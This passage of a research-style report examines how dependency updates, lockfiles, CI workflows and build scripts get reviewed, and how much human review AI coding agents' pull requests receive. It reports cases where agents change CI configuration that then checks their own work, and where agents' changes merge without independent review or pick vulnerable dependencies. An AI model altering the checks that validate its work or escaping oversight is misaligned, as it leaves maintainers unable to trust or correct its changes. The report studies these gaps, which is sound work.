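Many packages have only one or a few maintainers, who review outsiders' contributions but not their own or each other's. In 30% of packages, none of the updates had any reviewed changes, while in 9% every update was fully reviewed. If the 14 packages that changed in Ana's lockfile were typical of this sample, one or two of the updates would have been fully reviewed and about five not reviewed at all. Ana's team didn't open the lockfile either, so no one except the author may have read the new code in those five.

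### Patching quickly or waiting

A project that won't read its updates can still choose how soon to accept them, but accepting them late leaves known vulnerabilities in place. Mohayeji and colleagues estimated that a vulnerability reported by Dependabot had an 18% chance of remaining in the project for more than a year. To avoid such delays, Alfadel and colleagues recommended auto-merge for security updates, especially in projects short of developers.

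Accepting updates early carries the opposite risk, that a new release is malicious and nobody has noticed yet. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker took over an npm maintainer's account in September 2025 and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages. npm removed them after roughly two hours. Projects that merge updates within a few hours of release could easily take in such code before anyone withdraws it.

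This is the argument for a waiting period, also called a cooldown or minimum release age, during which a tool ignores a new release. GitHub added one to Dependabot as an option in 2025 (*Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age*). In July 2026, it announced that Dependabot would by default wait until a release had been available for three days (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*). Dependabot still opens security updates immediately, and a project can change the waiting period or opt out.

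GitHub bases its three-day cooldown on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. It concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases before anyone installed them. That seems right for attacks on popular packages, but widely reported incidents are probably not typical. A malicious release of a little-used package may go unnoticed for much longer, and undiscovered ones can't appear in the review. GitHub also acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's maintainer or compromised build systems.

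How much a three-day wait matters depends on how up to date a project would otherwise be. A study by He and colleagues examined 613 npm projects 90 days after they adopted Dependabot. On average, the releases a project used were 25 days older than the latest ones, and for a project that far behind, another three days would matter little. But the median was only 3.6 days, and for a project near the median the delay is substantial. The exemption for security updates helps, but only once the vulnerability is in GitHub's database. A release that fixes a flaw before anyone has published an advisory is delayed like an ordinary version update.

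Other tools have also added waiting periods. Most of the projects that He and colleagues saw leaving Dependabot moved to Renovate, a rival bot. After a series of attacks, Renovate's maintainers added a three-day wait for npm packages to their "best practices" configuration, as jvt.me's *Building a more secure npm ecosystem with Mend Renovate* (2025) explains. Projects have to opt in to that configuration. Package managers, which download and install dependencies, have added waits too. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) counts five that did so within six months. The table combines the bots' settings with the package managers' defaults from JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a help page for users of its package store.

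| Tool | What the wait delays | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Pull requests for version updates | 3 days |
| Dependabot | Pull requests for security updates | No wait |
| Renovate | Pull requests for npm updates | 3 days with the "best practices" configuration, otherwise optional |
| pnpm 11 | Installation | 1 day |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | Installation | 1 day |
| npm 11.10 and later | Installation | Off |

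Python's main installer, pip, and its newer alternative, uv, can also exclude recent releases, according to a list by the developer Willison.

Dependabot's cooldown on new releases delays only its own pull requests. If a developer or a coding agent adds a package directly, only a setting in the package manager can hold back a release that came out an hour ago. That setting can also block an urgent security fix, so pnpm, Yarn and npm let projects exempt packages by name.

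Some updates can skip the waiting period. Renovate normally doesn't create a branch for an update until the release is old enough, but Renovate's *Minimum release age* explains that a person can force the update through from a dashboard. Renovate doesn't enforce the age at all for some types of update, including certain lockfile updates. Instead, its settings for Rust packages add a note to the pull request for people to check the age themselves, which helps only if someone reads the pull request.

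### Who installs the release first?

An obvious objection is that waiting works only by relying on less cautious users to be attacked first. If every project waited three days, the argument goes, a malicious release would go unnoticed for three days and then reach everyone at once.

One reply is that the people who wait were never going to find the problem. InfoQ (2026), reporting on pnpm 11, quotes a Hacker News commenter: "The people who will benefit from a cooldown weren't reviewing updates anyway." The commenter added that without the delay, they would have been more victims. The evidence on Dependabot makes this plausible, since so many merges seem to depend on test results. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a victim can discover an attack without reviewing anything, for example by noticing strange network traffic.

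A stronger reply is that a malicious release can be found before it harms anyone. Researchers and automated scanners can examine a package as soon as it appears in the registry, without using it in a product, and maintainers may notice a release they didn't publish. GitHub says the delay is meant to give all of them time to act. Renovate gives a similar reason but says only that researchers and scanners will "possibly" detect malicious behaviour.

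Which reply is right depends on how people have discovered malicious releases. Universal waiting would do little harm if scanners and researchers found most of them, but it would delay discovery if ordinary users did. GitHub's figures show how quickly people caught these releases, but not how many were discovered by someone who had installed one. For now the question is partly theoretical, because npm's own wait is off by default and the other tools' defaults differ, so some users will still install new releases on the first day.

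In 2022, Imtiaz and Williams suggested that a registry could let developers anywhere review and approve each new release. Projects would accept a release once it had enough approvals, rather than after three days without a complaint. Finding enough reviewers would be difficult, since even among the most downloaded packages, more than a third of updates had no reviewed changes.

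## Why are lockfiles and build configuration hard to review?

People can check very little of a lockfile by eye, and review tools often hide the file. Workflow files and build scripts are easier to inspect, but many reviewers don't know enough about them to judge a change, and a one-line mistake can affect everything the project builds.

### What a lockfile records

*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Modelina, an open-source JavaScript library. Its manifest specifies version "^11.1.0" of a package, which means 11.1.0 or any later version below 12. The lockfile entry records the version npm chose (11.1.1), the address of the package file, and the other packages this one depends on. It also holds a checksum, a long string computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its checksum will no longer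 match the one in the lockfile.

One changed line in a manifest can rewrite hundreds of lines in the lockfile, because the package manager works out a compatible set of dependencies again. A new package brings in its own dependencies, which bring in others, and each one gets an entry.

Ben wouldn't have learned much from reading the 610 changed lines in Ana's lockfile. A version number doesn't show what changed in the code, and nobody can tell by looking whether a checksum is correct. A reader can therefore miss that a lockfile has been tampered with.

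But lockfiles also protect projects by keeping them on the versions they already use until someone updates the lockfile. Without one, each new installation of Ana's application could pull in the newest releases the manifest allows, including a malicious one published an hour earlier. *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, describes prevention as a limited benefit and puts more weight on what a team can do after an attack. The lockfile's history shows whether the project ever used the bad version, and when.

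A drawback of staying on known versions is that they go out of date. Gamage and colleagues cite research on npm projects in which pinning exact versions led to more vulnerabilities, partly because those versions became outdated.

### How lockfile designs differ

Gamage and colleagues compared seven package managers and checked whether 4,859 active open-source projects kept a lockfile in their repository.

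| Package manager | Records checksums | Records source | Default if manifest and lockfile disagree | Projects with a lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Continues | 53% |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | Yes | No | Continues | 36% |
| Cargo (Rust) | Yes | Yes | Continues | 71% |
| Poetry (Python) | Yes | No | Stops | 84% |
| Pipenv (Python) | Yes | No | Continues | 86% |
| Gradle (Java) | No | No | Stops | 1% |
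| Go | Yes, in a separate file | Yes | Stops | 99.7% |

The npm and pnpm percentages are shares of the same 1,916 JavaScript projects, so together they cover 89%. The Pipenv figure comes from only 29 projects. Gradle is the only one of the seven that doesn't create a lockfile by default, which probably explains why almost no Gradle project has one.

Some package managers continue by default when the lockfile and manifest disagree, so a team may wrongly believe that it is installing the locked versions. For example, `npm install` chooses new versions without warning if the locked ones don't satisfy the manifest. The stricter `npm ci` stops with an error instead, and the other package managers that continue by default have similar options.

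### What developers read

The researchers also interviewed 15 developers, nine of whom keep lockfiles in their repositories. All five who used npm or pnpm found the files too long and hard to read. Python developers had the same complaint, and one said, "I don't get a lot of value out of reviewing the diff". None of the four Cargo developers or the two Go developers complained about readability. A Go developer said that the file listing dependencies usually fits on one screen, because Go keeps the checksums elsewhere. With so few people, the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the differences in design, since npm's lockfile also includes licence and funding details for each package.

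Most of the developers who keep lockfiles said they check package names, addresses, versions and the number of indirect (transitive) dependencies during review. This is useful because the manifest usually doesn't show which other packages a new one brings in. One developer used such a check to persuade a colleague to drop a dependency that the project needed for only one file.

None of the developers paid attention to checksums. They trusted the package manager to verify them, which is sensible because a reviewer can't verify a checksum by reading it.

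Six of the 15 developers didn't keep a lockfile, and four of them said this was because their project was a library. A library's lockfile fixes dependency versions only for people who work on the library. When someone installs the library, the package manager chooses the versions of its indirect dependencies again. One developer said a lockfile would give a "false sense of security", because tests would pass with versions that users might not have.

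The evidence that people skip lockfiles when reviewing is weaker than the evidence that they skip tests, because there seems to be no large study of review comments on lockfiles to supplement these interviews.

### What review tools hide

Ben would have needed an extra click to see Ana's lockfile. According to GitHub's *Repository limits*, a pull request page automatically loads only 400 lines or 20 KB of any one file's diff, and it can't show more than 20,000 lines or 500 KB. The page also doesn't show the source diff of large lockfiles by default, according to GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request*.

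GitHub also hides files that it recognises as generated by a tool. It relies on a code library called Linguist, whose source code, as published by Debian, includes the comment that generated code "is suppressed in diffs". That source code lists the lockfiles of Cargo, Poetry and Composer (a package manager for PHP) as generated. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for Linguist, also lists npm's.

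Communities disagree about whether GitHub should hide lockfiles. In *Syntax highlighting for deno.lock*, a contributor to Linguist asked users of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, whether GitHub should hide theirs. The contributor explained that GitHub hides Cargo's lockfile but no longer hides Yarn's, because some communities think people should review lockfiles. Each project can also decide for itself, because GitHub lets it mark or unmark any file as generated in a settings file.

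Other review tools also hide or limit diffs. Forgejo's *Programming language detection* says the tool hides generated files by default, including various lockfiles. GitLab's *Diff limits administration* says the interface collapses large diffs and that reviewers can't expand the largest ones there. Bitbucket limits each file's diff to 2,000 changed lines, according to Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*.

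Hiding a lockfile leaves more room for code that a person can judge, but it probably also discourages reviewers from checking the parts they could understand, such as an unfamiliar package name. These pages include no data on how often reviewers open a hidden file.

### Checks that replace reading

A reviewer can check a lockfile change by regenerating the lockfile on their own machine and seeing whether it changes in the same way. Two Cargo developers told Gamage and colleagues that they do this with other people's pull requests, and one said the contributor might have included "something malicious". CI can run a similar comparison. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because a package may have had a new release in the meantime. A match shows that the package manager would make the same choices, but the packages could still be harmful.

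A script can also reject any entry whose address isn't on a list of approved sources. This is simplest for lockfiles that record the address. Lockfiles from pnpm, Poetry and Pipenv don't include a direct link, so the team also has to control which registries the package manager may use. Approved registries can still contain malicious packages, as the attack on chalk and debug showed.

Package managers verify checksums when they download a package. This check detects a file that has changed since the project recorded its checksum, but a release that was malicious from the start will pass. Go also uses a public checksum database, so it doesn't rely only on what the project has recorded.

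The remaining option is to give the reviewer something shorter to read. GitHub's dependency review lists the packages that a pull request adds, updates or removes, with the age of each release, the number of projects that use it and any known vulnerabilities. It also covers indirect dependencies, according to GitHub's *About dependency review*. For Ana's pull request, Ben could have read 14 rows instead of 610 lines. He would still have had to open the list, but a team can also add an automated check that fails if a new dependency has a known vulnerability. If the team requires this check, GitHub blocks the merge when it fails, as Microsoft's *Dependency review* explains.

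GitHub's summary of dependency changes can be incomplete. GitHub recommends also looking at the source diff, because the file may contain dependencies that GitHub can't interpret, or changes that don't affect dependencies. A malicious release published an hour ago probably has no known vulnerabilities, so the automated check would let it through.

### Workflow files

Build configuration controls the machines that test and package the software. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a workflow file works. An event, such as a new pull request, starts one or more jobs, each made up of steps. A step either runs commands directly or calls a reusable component known as an Action, which often comes from outside the project. Workflows that publish releases also need access to passwords or keys. An error in a workflow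 file can therefore expose credentials or put the wrong code into a release, even if the application's source code is fine.

A GitHub Action is also a dependency, though it doesn't appear in the project's lockfile. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues cite a study that found at least one security weakness in more than 54% of reusable JavaScript Actions. In 2025, attackers compromised a widely used Action called tj-actions/changed-files.

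As with Ana's four lines, a change to a workflow can undermine the check that the workflow runs on it. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a circular verification failure and say that a passing result then gives no independent assurance. That claim is too strong when the pull request must also pass other checks it didn't change, but the risk is a good reason to have a person read the workflow.

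These files change often, in small steps. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues followed more than 267,000 workflow files in over 49,000 repositories from November 2019 to August 2025. The median repository had three workflow files, and 7.3% of all workflow files changed each week. About three-quarters of the updates contained a single change, usually to what a step does or how it is set up. The study didn't measure whether anyone reviewed the changes. Small diffs are quick to read, but in these files even a small change can be important.

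Soualhi and Suleiman come closer to measuring review. They examined merged pull requests that developers and coding agents had opened in June and July 2025. They paired each pull request that changed both application code and infrastructure (mostly CI files) with a similar one that changed application code but no infrastructure. Among 79 pairs by human developers, 73% of the pull requests with infrastructure changes had a formal review, compared with 72% of those without.

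The results for agents were inconsistent. In 687 pairs from AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written pull requests, 53% of the pull requests with infrastructure changes were reviewed, compared with 48% of the others. In 80 pairs from another dataset, MOSAIC-3M, the figures were 36% and 52%. Infrastructure changes therefore don't reliably get more review, which is worrying given how much these files control. However, the study recorded reviews of whole pull requests, so a reviewer may have read the application code without opening the workflow file.

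*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) offers only indirect evidence. Projects merged 67.8% of agents' pull requests that changed CI configuration and 71.8% of agents' other pull requests. Ghaleb suggests that the difference may reflect slightly higher scrutiny, but worse changes would also be merged less often. Automated runs succeeded about equally often for both groups (75.6% and 74.9%), and Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. Circularity weakens this conclusion, since some of the runs may have used the workflow that the agent had changed.

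### Build scripts

A build script, or build specification, sets which files to compile, which libraries to include and which options to use when turning source code into a finished program. It can also run commands on the machines of developers who build the project, with whatever access those developers have. Mistakes can be expensive. Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2023), in *Code Review of Build System Specifications*, cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in less than an hour when an incorrect configuration setting reactivated outdated code.

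Their study is the best evidence on how people review these files. It covers 502,931 changes in Qt and Eclipse. The main comparison uses merged changes that had at least one reviewer and touched about 50 files or fewer.

| Files that received a comment | Build files | Production files | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with only one of these kinds of file | 5.9% | 16.6% | 12.5% |
| Changes with build and production files | 7.2% | 14.2% | – |
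| Changes with build files and tests | 6.6% | – | 12.5% |

In every comparison, the odds of a comment were at least twice as high for production files and tests as for build files. Spadini and colleagues found that tests are about as likely as production code to receive a comment when a change contains only tests. Build files still receive fewer comments when they are changed alone, so competition for the reviewer's attention can't be the main explanation. Many build changes, such as adding a new file's name to a list, may need no comment. The comparisons also don't adjust for the number of lines changed.

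But when reviewers did comment on build files, they often pointed out defects. Nejati and colleagues classified 500 such comments and found that 29.6% concerned defects, compared with 14% for production code and 9% for tests in earlier studies. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different projects. The higher share may also reflect who comments, since people who know little about the build system probably stay silent.

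Interviews with nine developers support that explanation. Eight said that reviewing build specifications was at least as important as reviewing other code, but eight also said that specialist build maintainers do most of it. One of these maintainers said that developers see build tools as a "necessary evil" and ignore them until they need them. Another developer thought close review wasn't worthwhile because a serious problem would break the build anyway. Some faults do break the build, but others, such as including the wrong library, may not. A maintainer said that a successful build shows only that "maybe this is an OK change".

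Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2026) note that automated quality checks rarely cover build specifications and that one change can affect parts of the project far from the edited file. They have proposed an experiment to test whether a tool that shows reviewers these wider effects improves their reviews.

### Generated code and binary test data

Generated code runs with the same access as handwritten code. Some of it is minified, which means a tool has shortened it until it is almost unreadable. According to RubyDoc.info, Linguist treats minified files as generated. It also treats the folder where npm puts installed packages as generated, and RubyDoc.info describes that folder as "not meant for humans in pull requests". Reviewers can read the original source and have CI regenerate the output, but this works only if the repository contains that source and the tool produces the same output each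 time.

Binary test data, such as the sample photograph in Ana's test, usually has no line-by-line diff. GitHub can display images, but a reviewer who sees a normal photograph has not checked every byte in the file. The data has no effect until a program reads it. It can then determine whether a test passes, or a build script can put its contents into the product, as happened in the 2024 attack on the compression tool xz. According to RubyDoc.info, an older version of Linguist also treated some recorded test data as generated, so GitHub may have hidden even test data that people could read.

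Very little is known about how people review either kind of file. Nejati and colleagues examined only production code, tests and build specifications. Teams can limit the risk by keeping test data out of release builds and asking contributors to include the script that created each binary file.

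## How much human review do agent-written changes get?

Published estimates of the share of agent-written changes that get no human review range from about 12% to 84%. The estimates all come from GitHub, but they cover different months and projects, and the researchers defined review in different ways. In projects where both agents and people write changes, agents' changes seem about as likely as people's to get some human attention, but much less likely to get it from anyone except the operator who gave the agent its task.

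### Where the 84% comes from

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev, all from repositories with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity on GitHub). About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI systems, so 84% had no visible human review.

People did read some of these pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if it had comments, so they would have missed a silent approval like Chloe's. They also included pull requests that nobody merged, so the figure doesn't measure review coverage.

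In the other 16%, human involvement was sometimes slight. People wrote 11,118 comments on the agents' pull requests. About 28% of these told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error, and 7% concerned other automated tools. The remaining 65% ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), and the researchers could not reliably separate the detailed comments from the brief ones.

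The 84% also depends heavily on one product, OpenAI's Codex. Soualhi and Suleiman looked at pull requests opened in June and July 2025 and counted silent merges, which are pull requests merged with no comment or review from any person except the author. In their version of AIDev, Codex wrote 77% of the agents' pull requests. Silent merges made up 79% of all the agents' pull requests, and Codex wrote 90% of those silent merges. In MOSAIC-3M, their other dataset, Codex wrote only 11% of the agents' pull requests, and 49% of all the agents' pull requests were silent merges.

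Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests by agents for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found a similar contrast. The agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, or the reviewer added commits, in 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, 25 of 107 by Devin (Cognition's agent) and 1 of 167 by Codex. Developers may check Codex's work before opening a pull request, give it simpler tasks, or use it in projects with looser rules, so its low count doesn't necessarily mean it needs less review.

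### Agents and people in the same repositories

The 61% unreviewed share is hard to interpret without knowing how often human-written changes go unreviewed in the same repositories. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in only the repositories that had both in their data. The table gives shares of all pull requests, calculated from their counts.

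| Who reviewed | Agents, all repositories (33,596) | Agents, shared repositories (9,616) | People, shared repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |

In the shared repositories, 71% of agents' pull requests had a review, compared with 65% of people's. But among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human-written ones. The table's figures of 6% and 17% are lower because they are shares of all pull requests, including those without a review. The share with any human involvement was almost the same, at 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people.

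The bigger difference was in what people wrote. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Someone may write an instruction after reading the code carefully and finding a fault, or after seeing only a failed check.

Agents' unreviewed share falls from 61% overall to 29% in the shared repositories because most of their pull requests were in other repositories, where 74% of the 23,980 had no recorded review. Many of these may come from projects where one developer works with an agent and has no colleague to review the changes. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so it can't show that reviewers would treat identical changes alike.

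### From mid-2025 to early 2026

Most of the AIDev figures describe a period when coding agents that open their own pull requests were new. Agarwal and colleagues also collected the pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. Each repository had at least ten stars and at least one human-written and one agent-written pull request. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written changes stayed at around 14%.

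Other measures moved in the same direction. Among repositories with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for people's.

Agarwal and colleagues think projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and later began to treat it like anyone else's. That may be right, but the mix of projects could also have changed. If early users were mostly developers experimenting alone, and larger teams with compulsory approvals adopted agents later, the unreviewed share would fall even if nobody changed their habits. The fall in the unreviewed share is also compatible with habituation, where individual reviewers check less as they see more of agents' work.

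In the same study, when every project counts equally, an average of 34.5% of agents' merged changes over the whole period had no human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. The 12% and 14% figures pool all changes, so large and busy projects dominate them. The typical project merged almost nothing without review in any month, which suggests that a minority of projects account for much of the unreviewed work.

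In projects that merge some changes without review, the share of agents' changes merged that way varied widely by type. It was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's changes, the share ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for continuous integration (CI). The breakdown leaves out projects that review everything, so the 69% doesn't apply to agent-written tests in general.

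Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects choose which agent-written changes to review by how risky the changes seem. This would be sensible for changes that can do little damage, but faulty tests can sometimes do more. It also differs from what Spadini and colleagues found before coding agents existed, when reviewers did not neglect changes made only to tests.

### Does the operator count as a reviewer?

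Agarwal and colleagues' 12% does not show who did the reviewing, because their measure of coverage includes activity by the person who opened the pull request. They also sorted merged changes by which people took part. The percentages are averages across projects.

| People who took part | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or operator | 40.1% | 21.5% |
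| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author and the operator as a reviewer, only the first row lacks an independent review, so about 65% of agents' changes had one. The figure for people's changes is 48%, not counting authors' reviews of their own work. If the operator counts as the author and the agent as only a tool, the agents' figure drops to 25%. Whether independent review is more common for agents' changes than for people's, or about half as common, therefore depends on who counts as the author.

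Suppose Ana had told a coding agent to fix the blurred photographs, then read its code before merging it. Because she didn't write the code, she might notice a mistake that she would have missed in her own, which is a fair reason to count her as a reviewer. But if she had misunderstood what caused the blur, the agent might have based its fix on that misunderstanding, and she would have had no reason to object. Nobody else on the team would have learned about the change or had a chance to reject it.

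Whether the operator counts as a reviewer should therefore depend on what the review is for. Operators can catch coding errors, but they can't give a second opinion on their own request or stop one person from changing the codebase alone. For the last two purposes, the better comparison is 25% against 48%.

Even if agents' changes were reviewed as often as people's, fewer people might have read them. A person who writes a change knows what is in it, even if nobody else reviews it. Nobody may have read an agent's unreviewed change, though some operators read the code before the pull request is opened.

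### Whose name is on the pull request?

Researchers often can't tell what an agent's operator did, because the record shows which account acted but not what role its user played. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account, so an approval by its operator can look like approval from a second person. Other agents work through the developer's account, so the operator appears as the author.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories where almost all the agents' work came from Devin. A third party approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's, and nearly all the approved ones were merged. Among those without third-party approval, 61% of people's pull requests were merged, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the agents'.

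Individual projects show opposite patterns that are not visible in the overall figures. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data, third parties approved 17 of 162 human-written pull requests, although 152 were merged. They approved 72 of the 169 written by Devin and other agents. Airbyte's developers could merge their own work, so an agent with a separate account was more likely than they were to need someone else's approval. In crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, third parties approved 205 of 284 human-written pull requests and 31 of 283 written by agents.

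In private companies, the record can be even less informative. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a fintech startup where agents acted through employees' own accounts. The company used its review records as evidence of compliance, but the account names in them didn't show whether a person or an agent had acted.

Agents are seldom recorded as the approvers of agents' work. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found 54 merged agent-written pull requests, 0.24% of those it studied, whose records openly attribute the approval to automation. In 33 of them, a person had finished reviewing before a bot merged the changes. The other 21 had no recorded review, possibly because of an ordinary auto-merge setting. Even when a human account made the merge, its owner may not have read the changes.

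One possible reason for the lack of independent review is that maintainers use agents in their own projects, where they need nobody's permission to merge. Soualhi and Suleiman tried to rule this out by looking at 2,232 merged pull requests from contributors with no formal tie to the project. Someone other than the author had reviewed 64% of the agents' pull requests and 83% of people's. The odds of review were still 64% lower for agents after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the project's popularity. But this analysis may not fully separate outsiders from insiders, since a bot account like Devin's could lack a formal tie to the project even when a maintainer gave it the task.

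Independent review may be scarcest where one person directs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests received a formal review from someone other than the author, using the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The rate was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific users may have caused it. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

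The main estimates are easier to compare with their definitions beside them.

| Source | Pull requests counted | What counted as human review | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all repositories | Merged or not | A comment by any person | 16% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, shared repositories | Merged or not | A comment by any person | 30% | 31% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | Merged, pooled | Any human review, including by the author or operator | About 88% | About 86% |
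| Agarwal and colleagues, whole period | Merged, average across projects | Involvement of anyone besides the author or operator | 25% | 48% |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | Merged, no formal tie to the project | A review by someone other than the author | 64% | 83% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Merged or not, five repositories | Approval by a third party | 35% | 53% |

The percentages for agents vary far more than the definitions can explain, because the projects and dates also differ. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. Agent-written changes get reviewed as often as human-written ones, or slightly more often, when any human involvement counts as review, but less often when the review has to come from someone else.

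### Why some studies find more discussion of agents' code

Two studies seem to contradict the idea that agents' changes get less thorough review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that review conversations lasted 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code than when they reviewed human-written code. Human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round.

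That study measured only conversations that had already begun, so pull requests without a conversation didn't lower the average length. According to Agarwal and colleagues, 50.2% of agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. The extra rounds also include replies by AI agents, and an agent that answers every remark will lengthen a conversation even if the reviewer puts in no more effort.

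*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests averaged 2.24 comments, compared with 1.54 for people's, but a small number of heavily discussed pull requests raised the agents' average. The median was one comment for both groups, and the researchers classed the overall difference as negligible.

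Agent-written pull requests can get more comments on average than human-written ones even if a larger share of them get none. For example, if 50 of 100 agent-written pull requests get no comments and the other 50 get four each, the average is 2. If 38 of 100 human-written pull requests get no comments and the other 62 get two each, the average is 1.24.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that changes written by Devin, Copilot and Cursor received more comments than comparable human-written changes, while those written by Codex received fewer. The mix of agents in a sample can therefore affect whether agents' work appears to get more or less attention than human work. The study doesn't clearly separate comments by people from comments by agents, so agents may have written some of the extra comments.

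It also gives some evidence on whether thinner review led to more bugs. The researchers searched for commits that seemed to fix a bug and traced the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. Agents' merged pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to have introduced such a bug, though the difference was mostly not statistically significant. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs in popular Python projects but less informative about security, because the method misses vulnerabilities that nobody has found and fixed. The agents may also have had easier tasks.

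### The dependencies agents choose

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examines manifest changes in the same 33,596 AIDev pull requests that Duma and colleagues used. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time (924 of 37,574 cases), compared with 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110).

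A fixed version already existed for 87% of the vulnerable dependency versions the agents chose, so most were avoidable. The agents' choices could also be harder to repair, since reaching a fixed version required a major upgrade in 37% of their cases, compared with 13% of people's. The agents' changes removed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while people's removed 1,975 and introduced 659.

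These percentages are shares of dependencies, not of pull requests. The human-written sample had only 6,618 pull requests, but they changed many more dependencies each. Per pull request, the comparison reverses. Agents chose a vulnerable version once for every 36 pull requests, and people did so once for every 10. The rate per dependency better measures how well each group chooses versions. The rate per pull request is closer to what a reviewer would encounter, although a few pull requests with many dependencies could distort it.

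The human baseline also seems to include pull requests written by bots or AI agents. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of these from their supposedly human data, which left 5,574. That implies they started with 6,618, the same number that Singla and colleagues used as their human sample. If some of the 1,044 were security updates from bots like Dependabot, automation may account for part of the apparent human advantage. Singla and colleagues treat the human figures only as context, because the two groups may have had different tasks.

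In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined 26,760 AIDev pull requests in four languages and found that agents added new dependencies in 345 of them, or 1.3%. The rate was 6.1% for C#, 2.8% for Python, and close to zero for Go and TypeScript. Agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies, and the packages they added most often were largely for testing and development.

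The 1.3% is the share of pull requests that add any new dependency, and the 2.46% is the share of added or updated dependencies that were vulnerable. Multiplying them wouldn't give the share of pull requests with a vulnerable new dependency, because the 2.46% includes updates and one pull request can add dozens of packages.

The two studies' totals are harder to reconcile. Singla and colleagues classed 45% of the agents' 53,277 dependency changes as additions, or about 24,000, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128 additions. Singla and colleagues covered more languages and about 7,000 more pull requests, and they may have counted a package again when an agent added it to a second manifest in the same project. These differences probably don't explain an elevenfold gap, so either method may have misread some manifests. The 1.3% is best treated as a rough figure and possibly an underestimate.

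Twist and Zhang also left out lockfiles, so their count doesn't include transitive dependencies. If an agent had added one package to Ana's project and that package had brought in 13 others, they would have counted one new dependency.

Projects merged 57% of the pull requests that added dependencies, compared with 73% of all pull requests in the sample. Maintainers may have reviewed the ones that added dependencies more critically. But some of these set up entire new projects, and maintainers could have rejected those for reasons unrelated to dependencies.

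A tool can prevent some of the agents' poor choices before review. *YUL* (2026) describes one that looks up each dependency in the package registry and blocks any version that isn't the latest. Without the tool, agents used outdated versions in 42 test runs with Anthropic's Opus model and 54 with a DeepSeek model. With it, they ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 and 52 of the 54. Using the latest release should avoid many known vulnerabilities, but it conflicts with waiting periods for new releases. Choosing the newest version that has passed the waiting period would usually be safer.

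### Deployment files, tests and documentation

Agents change deployment files in a small share of their pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman found that in the data from June and July 2025, about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, compared with 3.3% of people's. Another 4% to 5% of the agents' pull requests changed infrastructure without application code. More than 70% of the agents' infrastructure changes in the mixed pull requests involved CI files like the one Chloe checked.

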